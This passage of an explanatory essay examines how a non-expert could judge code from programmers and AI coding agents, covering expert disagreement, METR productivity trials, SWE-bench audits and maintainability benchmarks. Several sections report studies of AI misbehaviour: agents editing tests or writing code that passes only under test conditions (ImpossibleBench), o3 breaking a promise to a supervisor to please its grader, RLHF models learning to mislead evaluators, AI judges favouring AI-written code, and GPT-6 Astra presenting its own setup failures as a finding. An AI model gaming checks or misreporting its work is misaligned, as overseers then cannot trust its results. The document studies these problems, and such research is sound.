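| Structure, compared with the other commits | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
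| Structure, compared with the best code they had seen | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The published coefficients are for the average of all ten experts. The column for one expert, which is more relevant to a company with one engineering manager, converts them using the standard formula R/(10 − 9R). By this estimate, only about a tenth of the variation in a single expert's maintainability ratings reflected differences between the commits. Averaging three experts' ratings would raise that to about a quarter.

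The experts agreed most about how long the work would take. They agreed much less about maintainability and structure, where an evaluator who can't read code most needs their help. They might well estimate more hours for Tom's 900 lines than for Clara's 200.

There are reasons not to be too pessimistic. If most of the 70 commits were about equally maintainable, even good raters would have shown little agreement. The experts were also reading strangers' code, whereas a manager sees her own team's work for months.

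The model in the last column is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues trained it to predict the experts' answers from features of the code such as size, complexity and structure. It takes less than a second per commit and closely matches the experts' average estimate of hours, but it does poorly on maintainability. Its correlations for structure are higher but less meaningful than they seem, because the experts' average was itself unreliable. The researchers tested the model by leaving out one expert at a time, not one commit, so it had already been trained on other experts' ratings of the same code. The results therefore don't show how well it would do on new commits.

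A larger study found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) collected 1,976 ratings from 70 professionals and used them to label 519 Java files. Raters answered five questions on a four-point scale. When two people rated the same file, they differed on at least one question 73.4% of the time, though with five questions it is easy to differ by a point somewhere. Stronger evidence of disagreement is that 17.2% of pairs differed by more than a point per question on average. Two experts gave nearly opposite ratings to a file with unclear variable names and good documentation, and Schnappinger and colleagues could see arguments for both views.

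Among raters from the same company, such large differences occurred in only 9.9% of pairs. This could be weak evidence of the shared standards that Ouchi's clan control depends on, although colleagues may just have been familiar with the same kind of software.

The raters saw one file at a time. If Tom had put each copy of his price calculation in a separate file, they could have given all five files good marks.

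Less experienced raters also have trouble agreeing. For *ICAE-Bench* (2026), three graduate annotators scored the design quality of 200 AI-generated projects from 0 to 100. The agreement coefficient for a single annotator was 0.22. It rose to 0.37 when the calculation ignored differences in strictness, so part of the disagreement came from how they used the scale.

Reviewers may also react to the author instead of the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports this bias in an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers completed 1,788 reviews. Some engineers initially left no comments even on code with planted bugs. Forsgren and colleagues cite research in which women received more negative comments in code reviews than men did.

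This suggests that the shop's owner would do better to ask an expert for specific problems than for a score. Two reviewers might give Tom's code a 2 and a 4 for maintainability, but if one of them points out that the price calculation is repeated in five places, the other can check that. These studies didn't test whether reviewers agree more about concrete problems than about ratings, so this is only a plausible guess.

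### How well developers judge their own speed

The owner could also ask Clara and Tom how productive they are. METR's 2025 experiment, which DORA's report cited, tested this kind of self-assessment (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They defined each task before a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI for it. Defining the tasks first kept AI from looking productive just because it wrote longer code or people split their work into more pieces.

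The developers mentioned earlier felt 20% faster with AI but took 19% longer. They had forecast a 24% time saving, so doing the tasks barely changed their minds. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but it didn't include the speedup they perceived. Outside experts' forecasts were no better. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

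The developers recorded the times themselves, so they apparently misjudged the difference between working with and without AI more than the hours they spent. This comparison is hard because nobody does the same task both ways.

The measured slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude models from early 2025, before coding agents were common. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the new one. The confidence intervals for both estimates included no effect.

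METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, but its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favor high speedups. METR thinks AI probably did make developers faster by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

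METR then went back to asking people, with a more careful survey published in May that asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard they barely need because it takes an hour instead of a week.

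The value figures may still be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents were a convenience sample, and about 2% of those METR emailed took part.

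An evaluator who asks her programmers how much faster AI makes them may get an answer that is far off, even if they all answer honestly. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead, since they might give more grounded estimates, but it hasn't tested whether they do.

### What developers count as productive when they use AI

Time saved may also not be what developers care about most. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. 86% were satisfied with the tool, but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and perceived time savings was just 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were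 neutral or dissatisfied.

A manager could thus call the same tool a triumph or a disappointment, depending on which question she put on her dashboard. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 employees, three of them managers, to find out what else mattered. They identified six factors:

- whether developers can solve problems without searching the web or interrupting colleagues
- how much frustration and mental effort the work involves
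- how quickly and how well they complete tasks
- how easily colleagues can review the code
- whether developers build technical expertise
- whether they feel that the code is theirs

According to Chen and colleagues, the last two are largely missing from DORA, SPACE and earlier studies of AI assistants. Both are also hard to measure in the short run. One developer explained that if you wrote most of the code yourself, you know where to look when it breaks. A feature that an AI assistant wrote in an afternoon could seem to have saved time until it fails badly and developers have to find the fault in code they didn't write.

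One manager in the study worried that a new team member who needs to learn a technology will just accept code that works. Another was less concerned and compared some of the skills junior developers may no longer need to handwriting. If the first manager is right, companies that rely on AI today may later have fewer people who can judge its code. The study covers one company and mostly an AI assistant rather than coding agents, but agents could make these concerns more pressing because they do more of the work alone.

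## Grading coding agents with automated tests

A company that lets coding agents do much of its programming unsupervised needs a way to judge their work. It often uses an automated grader, a program that marks each code change as passed or failed, usually by running a set of tests. AI researchers also use automated graders in benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, and its later versions have been among the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents.

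### How SWE-bench grades a change

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The original tasks came from 12 projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. If the shop's refund error were one of the tasks, it would work like this:

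1. The agent gets the text of the issue ("Refunds ignore the new rule for sale items") and the shop's code from before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.
3. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the error is gone. One might check that a customer who returns a $50 sale item gets $50 back.
4. The grader also runs regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass. One might check that a $50 item bought with a ten percent discount still refunds $45.
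5. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

The agent's score is its pass rate, the share of tasks it solves. Nobody reads the code. An agent that corrected only the refund form's copy of the price calculation would pass, and so would one that replaced all five copies with a single shared calculation.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had unfair tests or unclear descriptions, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reviewed tasks that seemed sound.

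### A score that is also a reward

A pass rate is about as easy to understand as a metric can be, since anyone can see that 80% is better than 70%. It is also more informative than most numbers a non-expert could look up, such as a line count, because a test at least checks whether the code does something right.

A benchmark looks like what Austin calls informational measurement, since its purpose is to find out what a model can do. AI companies also use tests to supply rewards when they train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies train models extensively on coding, where it is often clear that success means passing the tests.

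Developers are supposed to keep a benchmark's tasks out of training, but an agent may still have spent much of its training earning rewards from very similar tests. Companies also advertise benchmark scores when they release a model, which gives them a reason to care about the scores for their own sake.

### When maintainers reviewed the same changes

In March 2026, METR published a study that compared SWE-bench Verified's grader with review by maintainers, the developers who are responsible for a codebase and decide whether a change is good enough to merge. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, together reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

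The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections probably reflect differences in taste, so METR treated 68% as the baseline for its reviewers. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's changes, the agent's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automated grader passes all the human patches, so its scores need no adjustment.

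On average, the grader's pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests did not meet the maintainers' standards, even allowing for how strictly they judge human work.

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons for rejecting a change that had passed:

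- poor code quality, for instance because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions
- damage to other parts of the program
- failure to solve the original problem

One would expect tests to miss poor code quality, but they are supposed to detect the other two. The reasons also showed progress that the pass rate mostly didn't capture. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of test-passing changes under review (60 and 63), and the newer model improved mainly in code quality.

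METR also converted the scores into the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time, but a manager who planned a project around the 50-minute estimate would probably expect too much of the model.

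In this comparison, the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, an important disadvantage because human developers usually get comments and improve their work before anyone merges it. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The agents also had an advantage, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

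The gap varied from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that reviewer may account for part of the difference. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to current agents. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this pattern mostly disappeared when it looked only at the best model of each period.

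### OpenAI's two audits

METR's study is mainly about tests that accept too much. OpenAI's first audit, from February 2026, found many that reject too much. It examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
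| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Tests check things the agent was not asked to do | 18.8% | The developers' fix resolved three issues, but the task describes only one |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains would then be weak evidence of better programming ability.

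Some models had apparently seen some of the tasks during training, because the tasks come from public code, which AI companies use for training. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required an option that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the option from training on the project's release notes.

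OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Models had improved quickly on this benchmark too, with the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this one of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

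An 80.3% pass rate is surprisingly high for a benchmark with this many broken tasks. If every broken task rejected correct work, an agent could honestly pass only about 70%, so the best agent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. In other cases the agent may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

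OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of these benchmarks, because its models are scored on them. But it documented specific examples, and the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice.

### Errors in both directions

METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests had rejected. It checked this on 31 changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. METR's small check was closer to a sample of ordinary failures, and correcting for the error it found hardly changed the result.

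The two kinds of error can cancel out in a score. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 60 are good. If the tests reject 10 of the good changes and accept 12 of the bad ones, the agent scores 62%, which is only two points off. A benchmark designer might be happy with that, but the shop's owner would be less happy, because 12 of the 62 changes she receives with a green check mark are bad and she has thrown away 10 good ones.

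Making the tests stricter doesn't reliably help the owner. A test that requires a particular function name rejects good work that uses a different one, and it doesn't catch Tom's copied calculation. To write a better test, somebody has to know which differences between solutions matter, and the owner uses tests partly because she doesn't know this.

### What agents do when they can't pass honestly

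Tests can also accept bad work because an agent has gamed them. Gaming is hard to measure on normal tasks, where honest work can pass too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by taking existing coding tasks, including some from SWE-bench, and changing the tests to contradict the written description. In the simplest version, one test requires a wrong answer. For example, if the description is for a function that recognizes prime numbers, a test might require that 7 is not prime.

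The researchers told agents to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that produced the expected answers only under test conditions.

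The rates depended on the setting. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of simpler, single-file tasks with one wrong answer. On single-file tasks with contradictory tests, it passed 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving agents an explicit way to ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of this gaming may happen because an agent has no other way to finish.

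Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the gaming but worsened performance on normal tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks but still allowed some kinds of gaming. On average across models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised their honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and their gaming rate from 33% to 38%.

Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, so a rate of 76% doesn't mean that GPT-5 gamed three-quarters of those. Programmers sometimes treat tests as the more reliable statement of what a client wants, but these agents had explicit instructions to do the opposite. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, though not necessarily better. Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

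### Training that favors pleasing the grader

A model that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to please its grader will write the same code as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished between the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The second copy should break the promise more often than the first if the model follows the leadership, and less often if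 it follows the grader.

The researchers tried this on versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what it believed the grader wanted in both cases, even when this went against the company's leadership. The effect also appeared in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership.

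This trend varied in strength between evaluations. The study followed one training run of a model that is now old, and OpenAI's customers never used these versions. It is still unusually direct evidence that rewards can change what a model responds to, not just how well it programs. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested an open model that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the normal version.

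An evaluator who can't read code could not rely on clan control with a model that writes good code only where it expects a grader to look. Clara's pride makes up for part of what the owner doesn't measure, but this kind of model doesn't offer that protection.

### How agents differ from employees

Agents are in some ways much easier to evaluate than people. The owner could have an agent build the discount feature a thousand times, starting fresh each time, whereas Tom would remember his first attempt. If the agent passed 80% of those attempts, chance would rarely shift the figure by more than about 2.5 points. She could also change one thing, such as the instructions, to see its effect. Zhong and colleagues varied their prompts this way while giving agents impossible tasks, which an employer couldn't give her programmers every week without soon losing them.

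Repetition removes luck, but not distortion. If the tests accept a copied price calculation, they will accept it a thousand times.

An AI company also has less reason than an employer to keep rewards small, because a model needs no compensation for risk. Training can also apply far more pressure than a bonus. Tom might think about his score a few times a day, and he might be ashamed to get caught padding it. Training can reward a model over an enormous number of graded attempts, and any habit that raises the score tends to become more common, even if nobody wanted it. A bad trick also causes wider problems when a popular model learns it, because it affects all of the model's users, while Tom's would affect only one shop.

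### Grading what happens after the next change

SWE-bench tests each change once and then discards it, so an agent never has to build on its own code. Several benchmarks from 2026 make agents continue from their earlier work. Pass rates on these benchmarks could give the shop's owner a measure of maintainability, which she can't see for herself.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 36 programs from scratch and extending them over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, an agent writes a search tool for Python code and later has to support several other programming languages. An agent that built the first version around Python alone may have to rewrite much of it. None of the 15 models completed every stage of any program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of stages.

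Scores on this benchmark have improved slowly. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, which means it passed three more stages than GPT-5.5. The standard is harsh because one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. When the earlier tests are excluded, GPT-6 Astra's score is 31.6%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. In 77% of runs, a growing share of its complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, and in 75.5% the share of wordy or duplicated code increased. Both problems were at least twice as severe as in 473 human projects. Telling agents to write clean code made the code better at the start but didn't slow its decline. These measures deserve some skepticism, since complexity scores often add little information beyond a line count, and the rules for wordy code drew partly on complaints from social media.

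In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents maintain real projects through up to 20 rounds of changes. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking something that had worked. Two Claude Opus models managed more than half, and newer models consistently scored higher than older ones from the same company. On tasks that agents had solved, 15 of the 20 models tended to beat the human code on a check of formatting and naming, so someone who judged by tidiness would have preferred their code. All 20 did worse than the human code on an index of maintainability.

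None of this shows whether ugly code causes the later failures. Two other studies tested this by giving agents the same follow-up task on human code and on agent code, and their results seem to conflict.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used only agent code that had passed the tests for the first task. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents still solved fewer follow-up tasks when they built on agent code than on human code, with a drop of up to 13.1 points.

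*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of three changes to 50 real projects. The table shows how often agents completed a later change with all earlier tests still passing.

| Later tasks | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
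| Agent's code already failed earlier tests (1,349) | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests (647) | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% partly reflects how success is defined, because an agent that inherits a failed test has to repair it to succeed, even though it wasn't told to. But those agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. When the agent's own code had passed every earlier test, it was as good to build on as the developers' code.

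The results may differ because Pan and colleagues studied small changes, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version. Patel and colleagues included larger ones, and their biggest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro. The results are also closer than they look, because in both studies much of the harm seems to come from code that behaves wrongly, and less from code that is merely unpleasant to read. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity and length mostly failed to explain the drop. Small differences in how the code behaved on errors and unusual inputs, which the first set of tests had missed, explained more of it.

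This is somewhat encouraging for the shop's owner, because tests can in principle catch wrong behavior. But it doesn't show that Tom's code was good, because his refund form worked on the day he delivered it and went wrong only when somebody changed the other four copies. The next programmer in both studies was also an agent, so the results can't show how much work a person would have with the same code.

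### Current models under broader criteria

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build maintainers' judgment into the grader. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each one. The grading criteria include style and whether a change touches only the necessary code, and an AI model checks some of these criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

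In one task, an agent had to route all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where warnings go, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. An ordinary test of the output would miss this mistake, which is a small version of Tom's.

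In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode scores, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 34.3% on the 100 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 54.6%, according to LLM Reference. Cognition had revised the benchmark in between, so the two scores on the 100 hardest tasks aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Agents have probably become better at writing code that maintainers would accept, but SWE-Bench Pro scores also rose quickly, and it took an audit to show how much was wrong with that benchmark's tasks.

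Security tests also broaden the criteria. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote working code in 64.8% of tasks and passed the security tests in 36.9%. The company, which sells security tools, threw out 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the original fix from training, and this may have lowered its scores. In an earlier test by Endor Labs, GPT-6 Astra wrote working code in 82.1% of tasks but passed the security tests in only 34.1%. An owner who checked only whether the code works would put GPT-6 Astra 17 points ahead, although GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse on security.

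## Whether non-experts and AI reviewers can judge code directly

The shop's owner could also ignore the test results and judge an agent's work herself. She can't read the code, but she can ask the agent to explain it in plain English, and she knows her business better than any agent. If the agent mentions that refunds don't account for discount codes, she can object.

### Business users who read an explanation

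*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well people in marketing, sales and business development can judge such code. Many people in these fields already depend on code they can't read. Of the 26 professionals the researchers asked, 18 used tools like ChatGPT at least weekly to analyze data, which often involves generated code.

In the first survey, ten people with no professional experience in programming or data science read an AI model's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. The questions included why sales had suddenly peaked on certain dates and how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200.

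Participants never saw the code. The model wrote and ran it, then described its methods and results. Virk and Liu checked each description by hand and corrected it where necessary, so that it was complete, faithful to the code and understandable to a layperson. The shop's owner would have no such guarantee, so her task would be harder in this respect.

Virk and Liu also tried to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words and then list any shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

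Even so, participants didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Several of the missed flaws had little to do with programming:

- The AI's explanation of the sales peaks ignored holidays. Most participants didn't notice, although holidays matter a lot in marketing.
- When the AI looked for ways to maximize sales, it considered only values from the company's past. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had before.
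- For the pricing question, the AI tested a single price, $1,000. Half the participants noticed.

The participants had some ability to criticize technical work. They reported 79 flaws in total, most involving technical content. But some of their objections were mistaken, and an evaluator who can't tell a good objection from a bad one may ask an agent to fix something that was fine.

A second survey tested clearer explanations with 18 people. When the AI's answer to the pricing question was laid out in separate steps, eight of nine people noticed the flaw, but only four of nine did when each step also listed two alternative methods. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. These groups are too small to show which format is best.

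Virk and Liu didn't give the same tasks to data scientists, so the study can't show how much of the failure came from a lack of expertise. Experts might also have forgotten about the holidays.

### Programmers who read the code

Another recent experiment suggests that expertise would help less than one might hope. It used assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a given condition is false. For the shop's refund form, an assertion might check that a refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid. Some researchers want AI models to write assertions so that developers can check a line or two instead of a whole program. This works only if developers can tell whether the assertions are right.

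In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, with a description and an AI-written assertion for each, and judged whether the assertion correctly described what the function does. About half the assertions were wrong.

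Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about four out of five whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. In the most extreme case, the function listed the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion failed if the first list contained the same item twice. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

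At these rates, a programmer's approval adds little information. If 90% of an agent's assertions are correct, about 93% of the ones she approves will be correct, only three points more than if she had approved everything. About five in six of the ones she rejects will also be correct.

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. Participants did worst when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, judging correctly 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment, though Kaufman and colleagues call the evidence for that difference anecdotal. They found stronger evidence that incomplete comments led to worse judgments than exact ones and made participants more confident than no comment did. This should concern the shop's owner, because she can rely only on the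 explanation.

More experienced programmers were no more accurate. Some expertise still helps, since everyone in the experiment could read Python and a non-programmer would have had to guess. But this result is more troubling than experts' disagreement about maintainability, which is partly a matter of taste, because an assertion is either right or wrong.

Spending more time may help. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. In a follow-up, ten developers talked through 50 judgments and got 11 wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgments, and seven of those were wrong.

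Assertions are also an unusual kind of code that packs a lot of logic into one line, and older models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) wrote the ones in this study. Programmers may do better with ordinary code, especially if they can run it.

### Training a model to win approval

Evaluators in an earlier study accepted many wrong programs even though they could run the code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answers people rate highly. They suspected that a model trained this way would learn to produce answers that look right to someone in a hurry.

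For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they looked at how people evaluate programs. In a pilot study, evaluators often wrote two or three simple tests and relied on the results. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's ratings.

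Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program. The table includes their false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs they accepted.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False passes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after its training, but the share of correct programs barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

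Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterward, they could pass all three to five of a student's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. One student found nothing wrong with a program from the trained model that passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled and harder to read, which made the students depend more on their tests.

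Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in a reading task, this time using rewards based on human judgments. People had three minutes to check the model's answer against a long text. The rate of false passes rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another.

The models were small and are now very old, and with only ten students the programming result was barely statistically significant. The mechanism probably still matters, because Højmark and colleagues later found that a much stronger model, o3, increasingly did what it believed its grader wanted. The earlier study also suggests that a better reward can reduce the problem without extra training for the students. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing all of a problem's tests, it wrote more correct programs, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

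### AI models as reviewers

If people struggle to judge code, the obvious alternative is to ask another AI model to judge it. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when they mainly want to finish a task, and that they can now ask an AI tool to critique or test it for them. The shop's owner has a stronger reason to use such a tool, because it can at least read the code and the owner cannot.

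Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge almost 2,700 functions, some written by people and some by the same eight models. The judges saw a description of what each function should do, and the researchers used tests to determine whether it did. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall:

| | Java | Python |
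|---|---|---|
| Correct functions it accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions it accepted | 50% | 35% |

A good reviewer would accept most working code and little broken code. GPT-4-turbo was only slightly more likely to accept a Python function that worked than one that didn't, and the smaller models were mostly worse.

The judges seemed to favor code written by AI, overrating functions from all the models and underrating those written by people. However, the researchers had kept only human functions that passed the tests, so a judge could underrate these but never overrate them. A fairer comparison includes only functions that worked. In Java, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the working human functions but 28% of all working functions, so it must have rejected less than 28% of those written by AI. This still looks like bias, but the human functions covered every problem, including hard ones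 that the models failed to solve, and GPT-4-turbo may have had more trouble judging those.

It is less clear whether models favor their own work over that of other models. GPT-4-turbo did, but the effect was negligible, and the other capable judges in the study didn't. In a more recent experiment with stories instead of code, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), judges only slightly favored stories from their own model family. But Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which the more capable models were just as biased toward their own output, and sometimes more.

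Favoritism matters more because the models' work often needs correcting. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A model can badly misjudge its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the previous round that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It gave them such a small token budget that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. If GPT-6 Astra had reviewed its own report, it might well have counted this finding as a strength.

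### Critics that point to specific problems

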